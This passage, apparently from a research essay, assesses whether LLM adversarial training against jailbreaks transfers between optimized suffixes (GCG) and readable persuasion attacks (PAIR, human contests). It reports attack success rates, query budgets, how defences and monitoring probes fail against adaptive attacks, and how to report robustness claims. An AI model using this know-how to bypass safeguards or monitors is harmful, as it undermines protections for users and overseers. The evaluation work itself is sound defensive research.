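The trained attacker doesn't fit neatly into either category, optimized suffixes or human-written jailbreaks. Its score against Circuit Breakers depended partly on the probability of the harmful target text, which GCG also tries to increase. But the paper's examples, which come from attacks on other defences, are readable requests and instructions. A defence that makes suffix search difficult can still be vulnerable to optimization over ordinary language, as R2D2 was to the stochastic few-shot attack in HarmBench.

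The study contains little evidence about gradient search because Nasr and colleagues used GCG on only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimized instruction to the prompt and doesn't train the model. GCG succeeded 96% of the time and the trained attacker 98%. The researchers consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text.

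The comparison between human attackers and automated search covered only prompt injection. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of its scenarios overlapped with the search experiments. In each of those scenarios at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario independently and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

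The contest also shows that a low success rate per attempt can make a defence look safer than it is. In one scenario, only 0.2% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with a defence that repeats the user's request, but participants still beat every challenge in the contest.

Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where training on fixed or weak attacks also failed. Only training against attacks optimized during training gave meaningful robustness to the kinds of attack used. R2D2 and CAT optimize attacks during training, so the results for Circuit Breakers may not apply to them. But the image results give no reason to expect that training against suffixes or embedding shifts will also protect against persuasion.

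### Tests from 2026

The most informative experiment would train several copies of one model, each on a single kind of attack, then run a strong suffix search and a strong rewriting attack against every copy. Studies from 2026 have done only parts of this experiment. For example, AttentionSwitch was tested against new GCG and PAIR searches only in the version trained on direct requests.

He et al. test their suffix-trained models only with suffix attacks. They leave out PAIR because it rewrites the request itself, which their training and theory don't cover. That is reasonable given what they claim, but their results therefore provide no evidence about transfer to readable prompts. Their GCG attack is also short, with 10 rounds of 128 candidates, or 1,280 evaluations per suffix. This is 0.5% of the 256,000 in the original set-up, so the attack may be too weak to test the defended models even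 though its suffixes are newly optimized against them.

*AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defending against suffixes from other models, tests replayed and re-optimized suffixes separately. The replayed suffixes come from 20 source models, and the re-optimized ones come from running 500 rounds of GCG on each defended model. Without a defense, GCG succeeded 77% of the time against Mistral but only 5% against Llama 3 8B.

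The paper attributes the 5% to Llama 3's strong safety training. However, GCG succeeded on 47.5% of requests against Llama 3 8B in *MixAT*, and Andriushchenko and colleagues broke the model on all 50 of their requests with an adaptive attack. The requests and judges differed, but the 5% clearly does not measure how hard this model is to break. A defence tested from a 5% starting point would also have almost no room to show an improvement.

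Stronger searches have changed conclusions about readable attacks too, as PAIR did in Akhondzadeh and colleagues' re-test of DAT.

### What a higher cost is worth

Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with large resources, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day. Defenders can reply that few real attackers have unlimited time and computing power, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters, for example, have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

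Some defences make an attack take more queries or more time even when they barely lower its final success rate. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the search needed a median of 14 queries against Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against MetaSecAlign. People's successful attacks took an average of 12.6 minutes against DERTA and 17.3 against LAT.

Attacks took much longer in a separate experiment by Li and colleagues on RMU, a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. Red-teamers without specialist training in biosecurity spent 240 hours trying to recover answers to 43 biology questions. They succeeded on 22, or about one every 11 hours.

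How much a higher cost is worth depends on whether anything limits the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success and the provider blocks the user after $k$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose training lowers $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 20% to 2%. An attacker limited to 10 attempts then succeeds 18% of the time instead of 89%, but one who can make 200 attempts still succeeds 98% of the time. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit attempts, although attackers may open new accounts. Nobody can limit attempts by people who have downloaded the weights, and those people may not need a jailbreak, since they can edit the model to stop it refusing.

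For transfer, the important cost is that of the cheapest attack that works:

$$C = \min(C_{\text{suffix}},\, C_{\text{semantic}}).$$

Making suffix search a hundred times harder doesn't raise $C$ if persuasion was already easier. PAIR needs far fewer queries than GCG, so protection that covers only suffixes may do little to slow an attacker who is willing to try both suffixes and persuasion. The main exception is an attacker who can reuse suffixes that someone else has already found.

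People can share successful readable attacks as well. Li and colleagues' red-teamers typically needed about 15 minutes to succeed, but Ha and colleagues could then reuse the conversations on other models with little work. The time it takes to discover an attack therefore overstates the effort later attackers need, unless the developer finds and blocks the attack first.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current methods for training models to refuse are not robust enough, so the Google DeepMind researchers add probes that monitor for requests related to cyberattacks. The probes reuse activations the model has already computed, which makes them more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model used as a classifier. Google has deployed such probes, although the paper says its techniques do not significantly reduce the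 success rate of adaptive attacks. A probe can still be worthwhile if it catches less determined attackers, and the paper suggests combining it with measures aimed at individual users.

### What a claim of transfer should report

Researchers who claim that protection transfers should report new searches for both optimized suffixes and human-written jailbreaks, on both the trained model and the control trained on plain requests. If they adapt the attacks to one model and only replay them on the other, the difference in results will partly reflect how well the attacks were tailored to each model.

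Every success rate should be reported with the attacker's budget. For GCG, the budget includes the suffix length and the number of rounds, candidates and restarts. For rewriting attacks and multi-turn conversations, it includes the attacker model and the number of queries, turns and retries. Zhang and colleagues found in *MT-JailBench* that such limits can change which attack looks strongest. Results at several budgets are more useful than a single figure because they show whether the success rate was still rising when the search stopped. If it was, the figure probably underestimates what the attack can achieve with a larger budget.

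A report should similarly describe its human attackers, including how many took part, how long they had and what they knew about the defence. Large contests are expensive, but Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers at least spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, and make it easy for others to try. A report should also include the at-least-one ASR across both kinds of attack.

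A suitable claim, with invented numbers, might be that 500 rounds of GCG succeeded on 5% of requests against the suffix-trained model and 50% against the control, while 90 queries of PAIR succeeded on 40% against the suffix-trained model and 45% against the control. At those budgets, suffix training reduced GCG's success rate by 90% and PAIR's by 11%.
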